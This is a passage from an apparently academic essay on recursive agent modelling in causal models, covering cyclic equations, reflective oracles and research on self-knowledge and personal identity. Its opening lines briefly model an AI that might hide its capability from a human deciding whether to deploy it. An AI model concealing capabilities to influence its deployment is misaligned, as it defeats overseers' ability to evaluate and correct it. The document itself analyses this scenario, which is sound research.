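This gives the outcome that seemed likely, and each step is a best response to what the agent believes. The method also assumes that agents are open-minded, meaning they give nonzero probability to every situation they could face. If an agent met a situation it had thought impossible, the method might not specify what the agent would do.

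The answer still depends on the fixed policy at the bottom, which the modeller has to choose. Suppose the imagined human expected the AI to report at random. She would then learn nothing from its report and would deploy the AI whichever report it gave, because deploying it is worth 0.4 to her on average. The AI would expect this, so it would have no reason to hide its capability.

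## Does recursive modelling of agents fit inside an ordinary structural causal model?

Much recursive modelling fits inside an ordinary structural causal model. Nesting that ends in a fixed rule adds variables but no loop, and if people share a common prior, one chance variable can set their types. When people have no common prior, Foxabbott and colleagues need a separate diagram for each view of the game. Even with a common prior, the modeller still has to specify the policies. If each person's policy is a best reply to the other's, the policies depend on each other and the graph has a loop.

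| Case | Example | Does it fit an ordinary SCM? |
|---|---|---|
| Nesting that ends in a fixed rule | A buyer imagines a seller who expects her to believe him | Yes, with extra variables for each imagined person |
| Endless beliefs with a common prior | Buyers and sellers know how often mechanics find faults | Yes, once the policies are fixed |
| Endless beliefs without a common prior | An AI misjudges what a test is for | Only as a family of models, one for each view |
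| Mutual prediction with one solution | Two dealers each set a price by predicting the other's | Yes, if the modeller replaces the loop with its solution |
| Mutual prediction with several solutions | Two friends will each pay a deposit only if the other does | Only with an added rule for choosing a solution |
| Mutual prediction with no solution | Somebody learns what others predict she will do and does the opposite | Only if predictions can be random |
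| Players who can assume anything they can describe about each other's beliefs | Ann has a belief about what Bob assumes about her | No |

### Policies that depend on each other

Suppose Rosa and Karl want to buy a car together. The seller wants a non-refundable deposit of $100 from each of them tonight, and Rosa and Karl can't reach each other. If both pay, they get the car and each ends up $200 better off. If only one pays, that person loses $100. Anyone who doesn't pay neither gains nor loses. If Rosa thinks Karl will pay with probability q, her expected gain from paying is 200q − 100(1 − q) dollars, so she should pay if q is above 1/3.

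An influence diagram of this choice has no loop. Each decision has an arrow to each person's payoff, but no arrow connects the decisions, because neither person sees what the other does. But the diagram doesn't specify either person's policy. *Reasoning about Causality in Games* adds a variable for each policy, with an arrow to the decision it governs, and a variable for each payoff rule and probability table. Arrows run into Rosa's policy from the payoff rules and from Karl's policy, because she should take both into account.

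Each policy variable also needs something like an equation, which the paper calls a rationality relation. Let r be the probability that Rosa pays and k the probability that Karl pays. If both of them choose best replies, then

r = 1 if k > 1/3, r = 0 if k < 1/3, and r can be anything from 0 to 1 if k = 1/3.

Karl's relation is the same with r and k swapped. At exactly 1/3, every policy is equally good and the relation allows them all, so it isn't quite an equation. The framework requires only that the relation allow at least one policy in every situation. A modeller could therefore use a different relation for people who settle for a policy that is nearly the best.

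A solution is a pair of policies that satisfies both relations. There are three: both agents pay, neither pays, or each pays with probability 1/3, which leaves the other indifferent between paying and not paying. These are the Nash equilibria of the game, and nothing in the model favours one over the others.

### One intervention, several answers

After both have made up their minds, Rosa's bank sends her deposit by mistake, and Karl doesn't know. This intervention sets her decision and leaves both policies unchanged. She gains $200 if both had meant to pay and loses $100 if neither had. In the third solution, Karl pays one time in three and she breaks even on average. An ordinary SCM would give one answer, but this model gives three. *Reasoning about Causality in Games* defines the effect of an intervention as the set of these answers. A modeller can still ask what holds in every solution,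 give an upper and a lower bound, or assign a probability to each solution.

If Karl knows in advance that Rosa has committed to paying, the intervention is on her policy. It replaces her relation with r = 1 and cuts the arrow from k to r, which removes the loop. Karl's best reply is to pay, and Rosa gains $200. Her deposit is the same as in the first story, but this time Karl could adapt to it.

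The paper's example is a worker who wants a job. The firm's hiring system can see whether he went to university but not whether he is hard-working or lazy, which are equally likely. A job is worth 5 to him, and university lowers his payoff by 1 if he is hard-working and by 2 if he is lazy. His average payoff is 5 in the equilibrium where he never goes to university, 4 where he sometimes goes and 3.5 where he always goes. If someone forces him to go and the system doesn't take this into account, his average payoff could be as low as −1.5 or as high as 3.5. If the firm knows that a lottery decides who goes, a degree doesn't reveal whether he is hard-working, so the system offers everybody a job and his average payoff is 4.25.

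Changing the payoffs can remove the ambiguity or create it. If the seller promises to refund anyone who pays alone and to add $10, paying is better whatever the other person does. Both then pay, and the seller never has to pay a refund. If instead the car is so expensive that Rosa and Karl would each lose $10 by buying it, the only solution is that neither pays. If the seller then cuts the price so that each would gain $200, there are three solutions again, so the effect of the price cut is ambiguous.

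### When a loop does no harm

Some loops have a single solution. Suppose two car dealers each charge $2,000 plus half of what they expect the other to charge, and both predict correctly. Then

p₁ = 2,000 + 0.5p₂ and p₂ = 2,000 + 0.5p₁,

and the only solution is $4,000 each. If the first dealer's landlord makes him charge $5,000, the second charges $4,500. Fixing any price still leaves exactly one outcome.

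Bongers, Peters and colleagues (2016), in *Theoretical Aspects of Cyclic Structural Causal Models*, study how much of the usual theory still holds when a model has loops. Such a model may have no solution or several. An intervention can also leave a model that had exactly one solution with none or many, as the price cut did for Rosa and Karl. The arrows drawn from the equations need not match the causal relations, so it can be unclear what causes what.

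In his 2000 work on the axioms of causal reasoning, Halpern treated models with exactly one solution after every intervention as a separate class, between models without loops and models with arbitrary equations. For arbitrary equations, he had to distinguish what would happen in every solution from what would happen in at least one. Interventions are well defined if, for any group of variables, fixing all the others leaves the group's equations with exactly one solution. An intervention fixes some variables and the rest form such a group, so there is always one outcome. The dealers' equations meet this condition. The relations for Rosa and Karl don't, because r and k together have three solutions.

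When a group has exactly one solution, Bongers and colleagues show that a modeller can treat it as a black box. For the dealers, the box takes in the fixed part of each price, c₁ and c₂, and returns p₁ = (c₁ + 0.5c₂)/0.75 and the matching formula for p₂. The resulting graph has no loop, so it is an ordinary SCM. However, it can't be used to work out what the second dealer would do if the first had to charge $5,000, because it no longer shows how each dealer responds to the other's price.

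### Spreading the loop over time

Another way to remove a loop is to index each variable by time. Suppose Rosa and Karl face the same choice every week with a new car, and each pays if the other paid last week. The arrows now run only from one week to the next. For any fixed number of weeks, the model is an ordinary SCM.

What happens then depends on the first week. If both paid, they go on paying, and if neither did, neither ever will. If Rosa paid and Karl didn't, they swap roles every week for as long as the model runs and never reach a solution of the loop. If they decide in turn instead, the outcome depends on who goes first. If Karl does, he sees that Rosa paid and pays too, and both keep paying. If Rosa does, she sees that Karl didn't pay and stops, and neither pays after that.

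By contrast, if the dealers start at $5,000 and $3,000 and each reacts to the other's last price, they move to $3,500 and $4,500, then to $4,250 and $3,750, and the gap halves every time. The loop in their equations describes where the prices end up. Bongers and colleagues note that models with loops can similarly be derived from differential equations by considering only the states in which the system is at rest.

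Adding time steps removes the loop, but the resulting model describes people who react to each other's past behaviour. Rosa and Karl choose only once, tonight, so they have no earlier choices to react to. The rounds would have to take place in their heads, and the first round would need a fixed rule. This gives the same finite nesting that the table begins with.

### Doing the opposite of a prediction

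Some loops have no solution. Suppose a program reads a description of a person and predicts whether she will pay a deposit, and Rosa can run it too.

1. Suppose the program always gives an answer and is right about everyone.
2. Rosa decides to run it on a description of herself, which includes this plan, and then do the opposite of what it predicts.
3. If it predicts that she will pay, she doesn't. If it predicts that she won't, she does.
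4. Both answers are wrong, so the program isn't right about everyone.

Mathematicians call this a diagonal argument. A faster or cleverer program would fail in the same way, because Rosa could run that one too. The program can be right about her if she never learns its prediction. If it works by simulating Rosa, it may never answer, because it must simulate her running the program, which simulates her again, and so on without end. Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2025), in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*, describe the same regress for two players who each try to run the other's program before choosing.

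In an SCM, let P be the prediction and D her decision, where 1 means paying. If the prediction is accurate, P = D. She plans to do the opposite of the prediction, so D = 1 − P. Together these equations require D = 1 − D, which neither 0 nor 1 satisfies, so the model has no solution without an intervention. The intervention do(P = 1) removes the first equation, and then D = 0.

Rosa's plan seems perverse, but ordinary competition can produce the same structure. In matching pennies, two players each choose a side of a coin. The first wins if the sides match, and the second wins if they differ. If the first player could predict the second perfectly, the second would want to do whatever the first didn't predict.

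### Ann, Bob and the missing assumption

Beliefs can produce a similar contradiction even if nobody acts on them. Adam Brandenburger and H. Jerome Keisler proved this in 2006, in *An Impossibility Theorem on Beliefs in Games*. Their argument uses a strong kind of belief that they call an assumption. Somebody assumes a statement about another person if she believes it and everything else she believes about that person follows from it. They then ask whether the following could be true:

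Ann believes that Bob assumes that Ann believes that Bob's assumption is wrong.

If Ann believes that Bob's assumption is wrong, then the assumption she attributes to him is correct, so she shouldn't believe that it is wrong. If she doesn't believe that it is wrong, then the assumption she attributes to him is incorrect, so she should. Abramsky and Zvesper (2010), in *From Lawvere to Brandenburger-Keisler*, describe this contradiction as a two-person version of Russell's paradox, which concerns the set of all sets that don't contain themselves.

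The theorem is about models in which Ann and Bob each have a set of possible states. Each state of Ann's specifies which of Bob's states she considers possible, and the same goes for Bob. Ann believes a statement about Bob if it is true in every state she considers possible. She assumes it if it is true in those states and no others. The theorem has three conditions:

- In every state, a player considers at least one state of the other player possible.
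- Each player has at least one state that rules something out.
- The model is complete. If a statement about one player is true in at least one state, the other player has a state that assumes it. The statements can use "considers possible", "and", "or", "not", "every" and "some".

No model meets all three. Suppose one did, and let W be the set of Ann's states in which she believes that Bob's assumption is wrong. The second and third conditions ensure that W isn't empty. By completeness, some state of Bob's assumes that Ann's state is in W, and some state x of Ann's assumes that Bob assumes this. Then x is in W exactly if Bob's assumption is wrong, which means exactly if x isn't in W, and this is a contradiction.

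Every such model therefore has a statement that could be true but that the other player can't assume. This is compatible with Mertens and Zamir's complete set of types, because that set contains every coherent probability distribution but players still can't assume every statement they can describe. Brandenburger and Keisler also show that complete models exist if the statements can't use "not".

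*A Non-Self-Referential Paradox in Epistemic Game Theory* (2016) derives a similar impossibility without direct self-reference, using a puzzle by the philosopher Stephen Yablo. In an endless queue, each person says that everyone behind him is saying something false. If one person's statement is true, everyone behind him is saying something false. But then the next person's statement is also true, which is a contradiction. So every statement must be false, but that would make them all true.

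The queue matters for causal models because its equations have no solution even though it has no loop. If the truth of each statement depends only on the statements behind it, all the arrows run towards the front. An ordinary SCM with finitely many variables can't have this problem, because some variable has no causes within the model and the modeller can start solving from there.

### Random answers

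In 2015 Benja Fallenstein, Jessica Taylor and Paul Christiano proposed a way for programs to get information about each other's outputs, and their own, without contradiction. The programs query a hypothetical device called a reflective oracle. Each query specifies a program, an output and a probability p. The oracle returns "yes" if the program gives that output with a probability above p, and "no" if the probability is below p. If it is exactly p, the oracle may return either answer at random.

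Rosa can now try her trick on the oracle by asking whether she will pay with a probability above 1/2 and doing the opposite of what it answers. Always answering "yes" would be wrong, because she would never pay, and so would always answering "no", because she would always pay. To be consistent, the oracle must say "yes" half the time, so that she pays with a probability of exactly 1/2, the only case in which it may answer at random. If she asks about 0.7 instead, it says "no" 70% of the time and she pays with a probability of 0.7.

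Without randomness, the answer would have to jump from "no" to "yes" at p, and Rosa's plan exploits the jump. Random answers fill that gap, so a fixed-point theorem guarantees a consistent set of answers to all questions about all programs at once. If a program never finishes, the oracle treats it as if it had produced some output. A program can estimate how likely another program is to do something, as closely as it likes, by asking about one probability after another and halving the range each time.

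Wyeth and colleagues use the oracle on a problem that Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer raised in 1993. Players who meet repeatedly and learn each other's strategies by Bayes' rule end up close to a Nash equilibrium under certain conditions, but each must have given some probability from the start to what the other really does. That requires a set of strategies that also contains the best replies of players who are unsure which strategy in the set they face. One small set works in a repeated prisoner's dilemma. Each of its strategies cooperates until some date or until the other player defects, and then defects for good. The best reply to any mixture of these strategies is also one of them. Wyeth and colleagues show that the strategies programs can compute with the oracle's help form a far larger set of this kind, which includes every strategy that an ordinary program can compute. They also prove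 that players can approach equilibrium in a game whose rules they don't know, if each repeatedly picks a hypothesis at random according to its current probability and acts on it for a while.

*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) adapts the idea to agents that are part of the universe they predict. Each agent predicts by averaging over many possible universes, and the oracle answers questions about that average. The possible universes can therefore include agents that predict in the same way.

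### What the oracle costs

No program can compute a reflective oracle exactly. The best available result is that, for some of these oracles, a program can print guesses that eventually settle on the right answer, but nobody can tell when they have settled. Wyeth and colleagues count this as an advantage because it at least allows approximation.

All the players must also consult the same oracle, which Wyeth and colleagues say is hard to justify for people. There are many reflective oracles, and they can disagree. If Rosa and Karl each ask whether the other will pay with probability above 1/3, one oracle can answer "yes" to both and another "no" to both, and each oracle's answers will turn out to be correct. Whoever picks the oracle is therefore still choosing between solutions.

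The method also requires people to be exactly indifferent between their options. In matching pennies, a player is willing to randomise only if heads and tails are equally good. Dean Foster and Peyton Young proved in 2001 that small random changes to the payoffs almost always destroy this balance, after which the players can't learn to predict each other. Wyeth and colleagues avoid this result by drawing payoffs and strategies from a list that programs can generate, and by letting the oracle's treatment of unfinished programs make the values of heads and tails exactly equal. This is legitimate in a proof but less convincing for people, whose reasons for preferring heads or tails on a given day don't adjust to keep the two equal.

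Once a modeller has picked an oracle, though, the model can be an ordinary SCM again. The oracle's answers become background variables with fixed probabilities. Arrows run from these variables to people's actions, and none run back. So if somebody forces Rosa to pay, the oracle still returns "yes" half the time.

### Does a person's model need the loop?

The case against starts with experimental games, where most people seem to stop after a step or two of reasoning about each other, so their models end quickly in a fixed rule. Wyeth and colleagues accept that limited computing power must end any mutual reasoning between people. The gap that Brandenburger and Keisler found also matters little here, because nobody holds more than a few of the assumptions that a player's language could express.

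A simpler reason is also available. Rosa acts on her estimate q of what Karl will do, and Karl's actual policy k can affect her only through things she has already seen or heard. If we replace k by q in her relation, the loop disappears, because q has past causes, such as what Karl did last time. The loop came from requiring everyone's predictions to be correct. Neither a model of what people actually do nor a model of how Rosa sees the world needs that requirement.

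The case for the loop comes from ideas such as mutual trust. If Rosa and Karl each wrongly think the other is a fool who pays every deposit, both will pay, just as two friends who trust each other would. But few people would call this mutual trust. Friends can rely on each other because each knows that the other is relying on them too. Common knowledge can also be described in a way that refers to itself, and people mostly recognise when they have it.

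The difference can affect what people do. Suppose Rosa and Karl each think the other will pay with probability 0.8. That is above 1/3, so both pay. If the loss for paying alone rises from $100 to $1,000, paying is worth 200 × 0.8 − 1,000 × 0.2 = −$40 to each of them, so neither pays. But both paying is still a solution of the loop, and two friends who are each certain that the other will pay would still pay at the higher stakes.

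An ordinary SCM can represent this difference without a loop. A modeller can test whether trust is mutual by setting each person's estimate to the other's actual probability of paying and checking whether either policy changes. Nothing changes for the friends. Rosa and Karl both intend to stop paying at the higher stakes, so the intervention sets both estimates to 0, and they still don't pay. Mutual distrust also passes the test, so mutual trust has the further requirement that both of them pay. The loop is then a condition that the modeller checks from outside the model.

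Wyeth and colleagues speculate that members of a common culture might share something like an oracle. In a causal model, a convention could play this role. If everyone in a town expects people to keep agreements like this one, the convention is a common cause of Rosa's estimate and Karl's, and the model predicts a single outcome for an intervention on it. But a convention covers only situations in which people already know what to expect. If the seller introduces a kind of deposit that nobody in the town has seen before, the payoffs may again be consistent with both people paying or neither paying, and the model needs a further assumption about which outcome they will expect.

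## How does a person's model represent the person who holds it?

Rosa's decision about the deposit depends on what she thinks Karl will do. Her model of the evening must also include Rosa herself, because the outcome depends on her choice too. Likewise, the car seller appears in his own model of the sale, although our table of equations describes him from outside.

To tell a simple lie, a car seller may only need to think that the car is faulty. He also needs the thought "I know that it is faulty" when he wonders how much the buyer thinks he knows, because he then has to compare what he believes with what she thinks he believes. He needs it too if he cares about being honest, because he can't count a lie as a loss to himself unless his model has a variable for his own belief.

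Guilt, promises and consent also require variables for the person's own knowledge, choices and actions. Karl feels guilty if he thinks he knowingly let Rosa down. Someone who promises to pay on Friday is talking about a choice she hasn't made yet. A patient who consents to an operation has to think of herself as the person giving permission.

People would need to model themselves even if they had no moral concerns. *Representing the Self in Predictive Processing* explains this with the theory that the brain constantly predicts its sensations by modelling their causes, which include the person herself. For example, a driver expects the engine to roar if she has just pressed the pedal, but the same roar worries her if she hasn't. Bennett, in *No Selves, No Consciousness*, describes the most basic self as a tag that separates interventions from observations, which makes it possible to learn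 what causes what.

### Two routes to one's own beliefs

Let K be the probability that the seller gives to the fault, as before, and let J be the probability he thinks he gives to it. Two accounts differ on which arrows lead into J. On one account, he applies his theory of mind to himself and infers his belief from what he has seen, said and done. On the other, he has privileged access to his own mind, so an arrow runs directly from K to J.

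Gopnik (1993), in *How we know our minds*, uses evidence from children to argue for the first account. Many three-year-olds consistently misreport mental states they were in a moment ago, and they have similar trouble with other people's. In a typical test, a child opens a candy box and finds pencils inside. Three-year-olds say they always thought it held pencils, and that other people will think so too. By about four, they understand that they and others can be wrong about the box. If children could observe their own beliefs directly, we might expect them to report those beliefs correctly much earlier. But the test is about a past belief, and a child could know exactly what she thinks now and still have to guess what she thought before she opened the box.

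Nichols and Stich (2004), in *Reading One's Own Mind*, find the strictest version of the first account absurd, because it implies that people learn their own mental states only from their behaviour. People can sit still and say what they are thinking about, or how they have just solved a sum, although their behaviour reveals almost nothing. Gopnik suggested that people might also detect some vague internal activity, which she called "the Cartesian buzz". Nichols and Stich don't see how someone could learn from a buzz that he wants to spend Christmas in Paris. They propose that a separate mechanism monitors a person's own mental states.

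*How we know our own minds* (Carruthers, 2009) defends a version of the first account that avoids the joke. Carruthers accepts that people can introspect perceptions and mental images, but he thinks they always learn their own beliefs and desires through fast, unconscious interpretation. A seller sitting quietly might imagine the clutch failing and conclude that he thinks the car is faulty. Carruthers also argues that developmental and clinical evidence doesn't show that people can read their own minds without being able to read other minds. *Guilt by dissociation* (Robbins, 2009) replies that this conclusion is "premature at best".

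An ideal experiment would change K without affecting anything the seller could use as a clue. J would then change only if the seller had privileged access to K. Nobody can change a belief without also changing such clues, so much of the debate concerns cases in which people are wrong about themselves.

### Reasons for choices nobody made

*Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), by the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson, describes shoppers who examined four pairs of stockings laid out in a row and picked the best. The pairs were identical, but shoppers chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left. Nobody mentioned position as a reason, and nearly everyone denied its influence when asked. Nisbett and Wilson also found that outsiders who only heard about a situation often gave the same explanations as the people who had been in it. They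 concluded that both groups relied on common theories about what influences people.

Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues (2005) asked 120 people to choose the more attractive of two faces in 15 pairs of photographs. For three of the pairs, the experimenter used a card trick to hand over the rejected photograph and asked the participant to explain the choice. Participants detected no more than about a quarter of the switches, even counting those they reported only afterwards. In the other cases, they explained a choice they hadn't made. One man said he liked the woman's earrings, although the woman he had chosen wasn't wearing any. Johansson and colleagues call this choice blindness.

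Defenders of introspection reply that the effect of position on the stockings appears only when we compare many shoppers, so one shopper could not have discovered it by looking inward. Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon also argued that people report their thoughts accurately if they speak while working on a problem, and go wrong mainly when someone later asks them for causes. Claire Petitmengin and colleagues (2013) repeated the photograph experiment, but an interviewer first helped some participants recall how they had chosen. These participants detected 80% of the switches. This suggests that people can recover much of what led to a choice, although the interview may simply have helped them remember the face.

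The failures mostly concern why people did something, so they are weaker evidence about whether people know what they currently think. Nichols and Stich separate detecting a mental state from reasoning about it, and they expect the two to use different mechanisms in one's own case. If they are right, the seller may know that he thinks the car is faulty, and that he lied when he called it sound, but be wrong about what he intended by lying. He may say that he didn't want to alarm the buyer, although he would have warned her if no money had been at stake.

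### A choice as a cause and as a clue

People also learn about themselves from what they choose. If someone forces a seller to disclose a fault, the disclosure doesn't show that he is honest. Sloman and Hagmayer (2006), in *The causal psycho-logic of choice*, give the general rule that an event set by an intervention is not evidence about its normal causes. They regard choosing as an intervention, so on their account a person should not treat a deliberate choice as evidence about himself.

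In *Decision makers conceive of their choices as interventions*, Hagmayer and Sloman (2009) ran four experiments to test whether people choose by what their action would cause, rather than only by what it is correlated with. In one problem, 82 of 100 men who help with household chores are in good health, compared with 32 of 100 men who don't. A friend who does no chores wants to know whether he should start. If chores improve health because they are exercise, starting raises his chance of good health from 32% to 82%. If the difference arises because more concerned men both do chores and look after their health, starting leaves his chance at 32%, since it won't make him more concerned. Participants recommended chores more often when given the exercise explanation, although the statistics were the same.

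Quattrone and Tversky (1984), in *Causal versus diagnostic contingencies*, found that people sometimes act to produce favorable signs about themselves. They asked 38 students to hold a forearm in cold water before and after exercise. Some students heard that people with healthy hearts can bear the cold for longer after exercise, and others heard that they can bear it for less time. Keeping an arm in water can't change someone's heart, but after exercise 27 of the 38 changed how long they kept it there in the direction that indicated a healthy heart. Only nine admitted trying to. Most of those who denied trying concluded that their hearts were healthy, while most of those who admitted it did not.

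Sloman, Fernbach and Hagmayer (2010), in *Self-deception requires vagueness*, suggest that the two results fit together because people intervene but sometimes choose to see their action as an observation, so that it supports a flattering conclusion. This requires some vagueness about what they did. In four experiments, participants followed dots on a screen after learning that speed was a sign of high or low intelligence. They shifted their speed in the flattering direction only when the feedback on their performance was vague.

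*Self-deception as self-signalling* (Mijović-Prelec and Prelec, 2010) models some acts as signals that people send to themselves. Suppose a seller thinks there is a 50% chance that he is honest and would always disclose a fault, and a 50% chance that he is a less honest person who would disclose it a quarter of the time. If he discloses the fault and treats this as an observation, his probability of being honest rises to 0.5/0.625 = 80%. If he sees that he disclosed it only to get this good news about himself, the probability should stay at 50%.

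The rule that a choice is an intervention seems to conflict with the obvious fact that choices have causes, including the chooser's character. Christopher Meek and Clark Glymour proposed in 1994 that decision theory should treat options as interventions. Schwarz, in *Interventionist decision theory without interventions*, describes three problems with their proposal and thinks that fixing them leads back roughly to the older theories of David Lewis and Brian Skyrms. Lewis's rule for the value of an act a is

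U(a) = Σ P(k) × u(a, k),

where each k is a complete hypothesis about how outcomes depend on what the agent does, and P(k) is its probability before she chooses. Because P(k) doesn't change with a, the friend can admit that men's characters affect whether they do chores and still not count starting chores as evidence about his own.

In *The Chances of Choices*, Stern points out that an intervention can be evidence about things it doesn't affect if the agent has "exotic evidence" about what will happen later. Suppose Rosa's car has a 20% chance of a hidden fault that a service can't detect or repair. The car will break down if it has the fault or if she skips the service, and an infallible fortune-teller tells her it will break down. If she skips the service, the chance of a fault is still 20%, but if she has the car serviced, the fault is certain. Her choice is therefore evidence about a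 fault it doesn't cause. Such cases are rare, so the simple rule works for most decisions.

### Betting on your own decision

The philosophers Wolfgang Spohn and Isaac Levi defended versions of a stronger claim, that people can't give any probabilities to their own options while deciding between them. One argument for it concerns bets, which many theorists use to measure probabilities. Suppose that paying a deposit is worth $20 more to Rosa than not paying. Someone offers her, for $10, a ticket that pays $50 if she doesn't pay the deposit. If she buys the ticket and doesn't pay, she makes $40 on the bet, which is more than the $20 she gives up. The price she would accept for the ticket therefore depends on what she can earn by changing her decision, and it can't be used to measure how likely she thought she was to pay.

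Alan Hájek rejects this argument in *Deliberation Welcomes Prediction* (2016). A probability can exist even if bets are a poor way of measuring it. A cold thermometer changes the temperature of a small cup of tea, but the tea had a temperature before the thermometer went in. Karl can also assign a probability to Rosa paying, and if he has good evidence for it, it seems odd that she can't use the same evidence. She could reply that she can defy any prediction she hears, as she did with the program that tried to predict her, but she may not want to defy it.

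Defenders of the claim can still accept predictions of later choices. A man who is trying to stop smoking may know that he would probably accept a cigarette at a party tomorrow, and decide tonight not to go. His model needs two kinds of variable for his own choices. Tonight's choice works like the decision variable in an influence diagram, whose equation he has not yet filled in. He represents tomorrow's choice as he would someone else's, with causes and probabilities, so he can plan around it. A person making a promise has to use both kinds, because she decides now to promise and has to predict whether she will keep it.

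### Which changes leave the same person?

Someone who makes a promise also assumes that they will still be the same person when it is time to keep it. In *Beliefs About the Causal Structure of the Self-Concept*, Chen, Urminsky and Bartels (2016) asked which changes people think would disrupt that continuity. They predicted that the more causal connections a feature has to a person's other features, the more it matters to that person's identity.

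In the first experiment, 239 people considered 16 features, including honesty, loyalty, childhood memories, shyness, hobbies and height. For each feature, they chose which of the others it caused and rated from 0 to 100 how much a change in it would disrupt the person's identity. Some answered about themselves, some about a friend or relative, and some about people in general. On average they reported 38 causal links out of a possible 240. The table shows how strongly the number of links correlated with the disruption ratings.

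| Whose identity | Average ratings, all 16 features | Within each participant, all 16 features | Within each participant, 12 important features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Their own | 0.60 | 0.34 | 0.15 |
| Someone close | 0.62 | 0.38 | 0.17 |
| People in general | 0.44 | 0.30 | 0.10 |

The last column leaves out height, hunger, and knowledge of maths and music, which the researchers had included because they expected them to matter little. Much of the correlation comes from the contrast between these features and the rest. When another 189 people listed important features of themselves or of someone close to them, the correlations within participants were 0.24 and 0.21.

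The third experiment varied the causal structure. In one version of the story, Jack's memories of a lonely childhood made him shy, awkward and fond of solitary activities. In another, his shyness caused the other three. The 56 participants then decided which of two people was more likely to be Jack, one who lacked the cause or one who lacked one of its effects. In 70% of their choices, they picked the person who had kept the cause.

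This could mean that people care about causes or about connections, because the cause had three links and each effect had one. Chen and colleagues therefore reversed the arrows, so that three features jointly caused a fourth. Only 39% of participants' choices now went to the person who had kept a cause. They treated the feature with the most links as the most important even when it was an effect.

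Counting links does not account for the kind of change that occurs. *Neuroethics Symposium on Tobia's "Personal Identity, Direction of Change, and Neuroethics"* describes Kevin Tobia's finding that people may see someone as the same person after a very large improvement but not after a smaller change for the worse. In *How personal theories of the self shape beliefs about identity continuity*, Molouki, Chen and colleagues propose that people also have theories of how they will develop, and that changes that don't fit these theories disrupt identity. A young seller who expects to become more honest with age may therefore feel he is the same person when he does, even if honesty is linked to almost everything else about him.

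These studies describe what people believe holds a person together. A rating of 90 for a change in honesty doesn't show that honesty really has that place among the causes of someone's behaviour. The list also has no variable for the "I" that is supposed to have these features and make the decisions.

### The decider in the model

Steven Byrnes, in *The Active Self*, part of his 2024 series *Intuitive Self-Models*, argues that the "I" in a person's model of herself is something her brain invents to make predictions. He starts with a person watching a live mouse. She can't predict its movements in detail, however long she watches, so her brain models the mouse as unpredictable by nature. If she can predict where its movements will end up, she says it wants to get there.

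Byrnes thinks people then find the same pattern in their own minds. When an idea appeals to someone, plans for carrying it out come to mind. She can't predict the plans, but she can predict their purpose. Her brain explains this with an entity that wants things and makes decisions, which Byrnes calls the Active Self. In her model, this entity is inherently unpredictable, so no earlier cause can fully determine what it decides. Byrnes argues that nothing in the brain fits this description, since every decision comes from the brain as a whole.

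Byrnes's *Rooting Out Free Will Intuitions* describes a woman struggling to get out of bed to catch a train because her pillow is soft. In her own model, she wants to get up and an urge from outside her is holding her back. Byrnes's explanation is that her brain finds two thoughts attractive, one of herself getting up and one of the pillow. She counts the first as her own desire because she appears in it and likes seeing herself that way.

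Byrnes's evidence includes people who say after long meditation that they no longer feel they make decisions. If the Active Self, an uncaused decider, were the source of motivation, these people should do very little, yet many of them write books or pursue tenure. This suggests that people can be motivated without the concept, but it doesn't show that the concept refers to nothing. Aristotle wrongly thought the sun was attached to a transparent sphere, but his word for it still referred to the sun. "I" could similarly refer to the planning that goes on in a person's brain, even if that person describes it wrongly. Byrnes denies only that there is an uncaused decider. He accepts that the behaviour people explain with it is real, and that many other parts of people's self-models are accurate.

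How a person's model represents her own decisions matters for values that mention the self. Suppose a buyer wants the decision to buy a car to be her own. If she means that nothing else determined it, no purchase could satisfy her, because her value, like a concern for the happiness of ghosts, refers to something that doesn't exist. If she means that it came from her own planning and not from the salesman's pressure, some purchases could satisfy her. Her model may not settle which she means, because she has never had to distinguish the two before.

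Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, suggests using the same structure in machines. An AI that watches a video of Alice helping Bob might represent the event as "X helps Y". If developers could find that representation, they might replace Alice with the AI's concept of itself and Bob with its supervisor, and make the result attractive to the AI. He warns that a lot could still go wrong. What the AI came to value would depend on what it counts as itself.

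People's own values also depend on how their models represent the self. Byrnes describes a man who is trying to quit smoking and thinks of a cigarette at the bottom of his father's bag. He unpacks the bag, takes the cigarette and repacks everything, and later says he did it without thinking. Suppose he had promised his wife he would stop. If the promise covers only what his Active Self decides, he can say that he wasn't himself and didn't really break it. His wife can reply that repacking the bag was deliberate.
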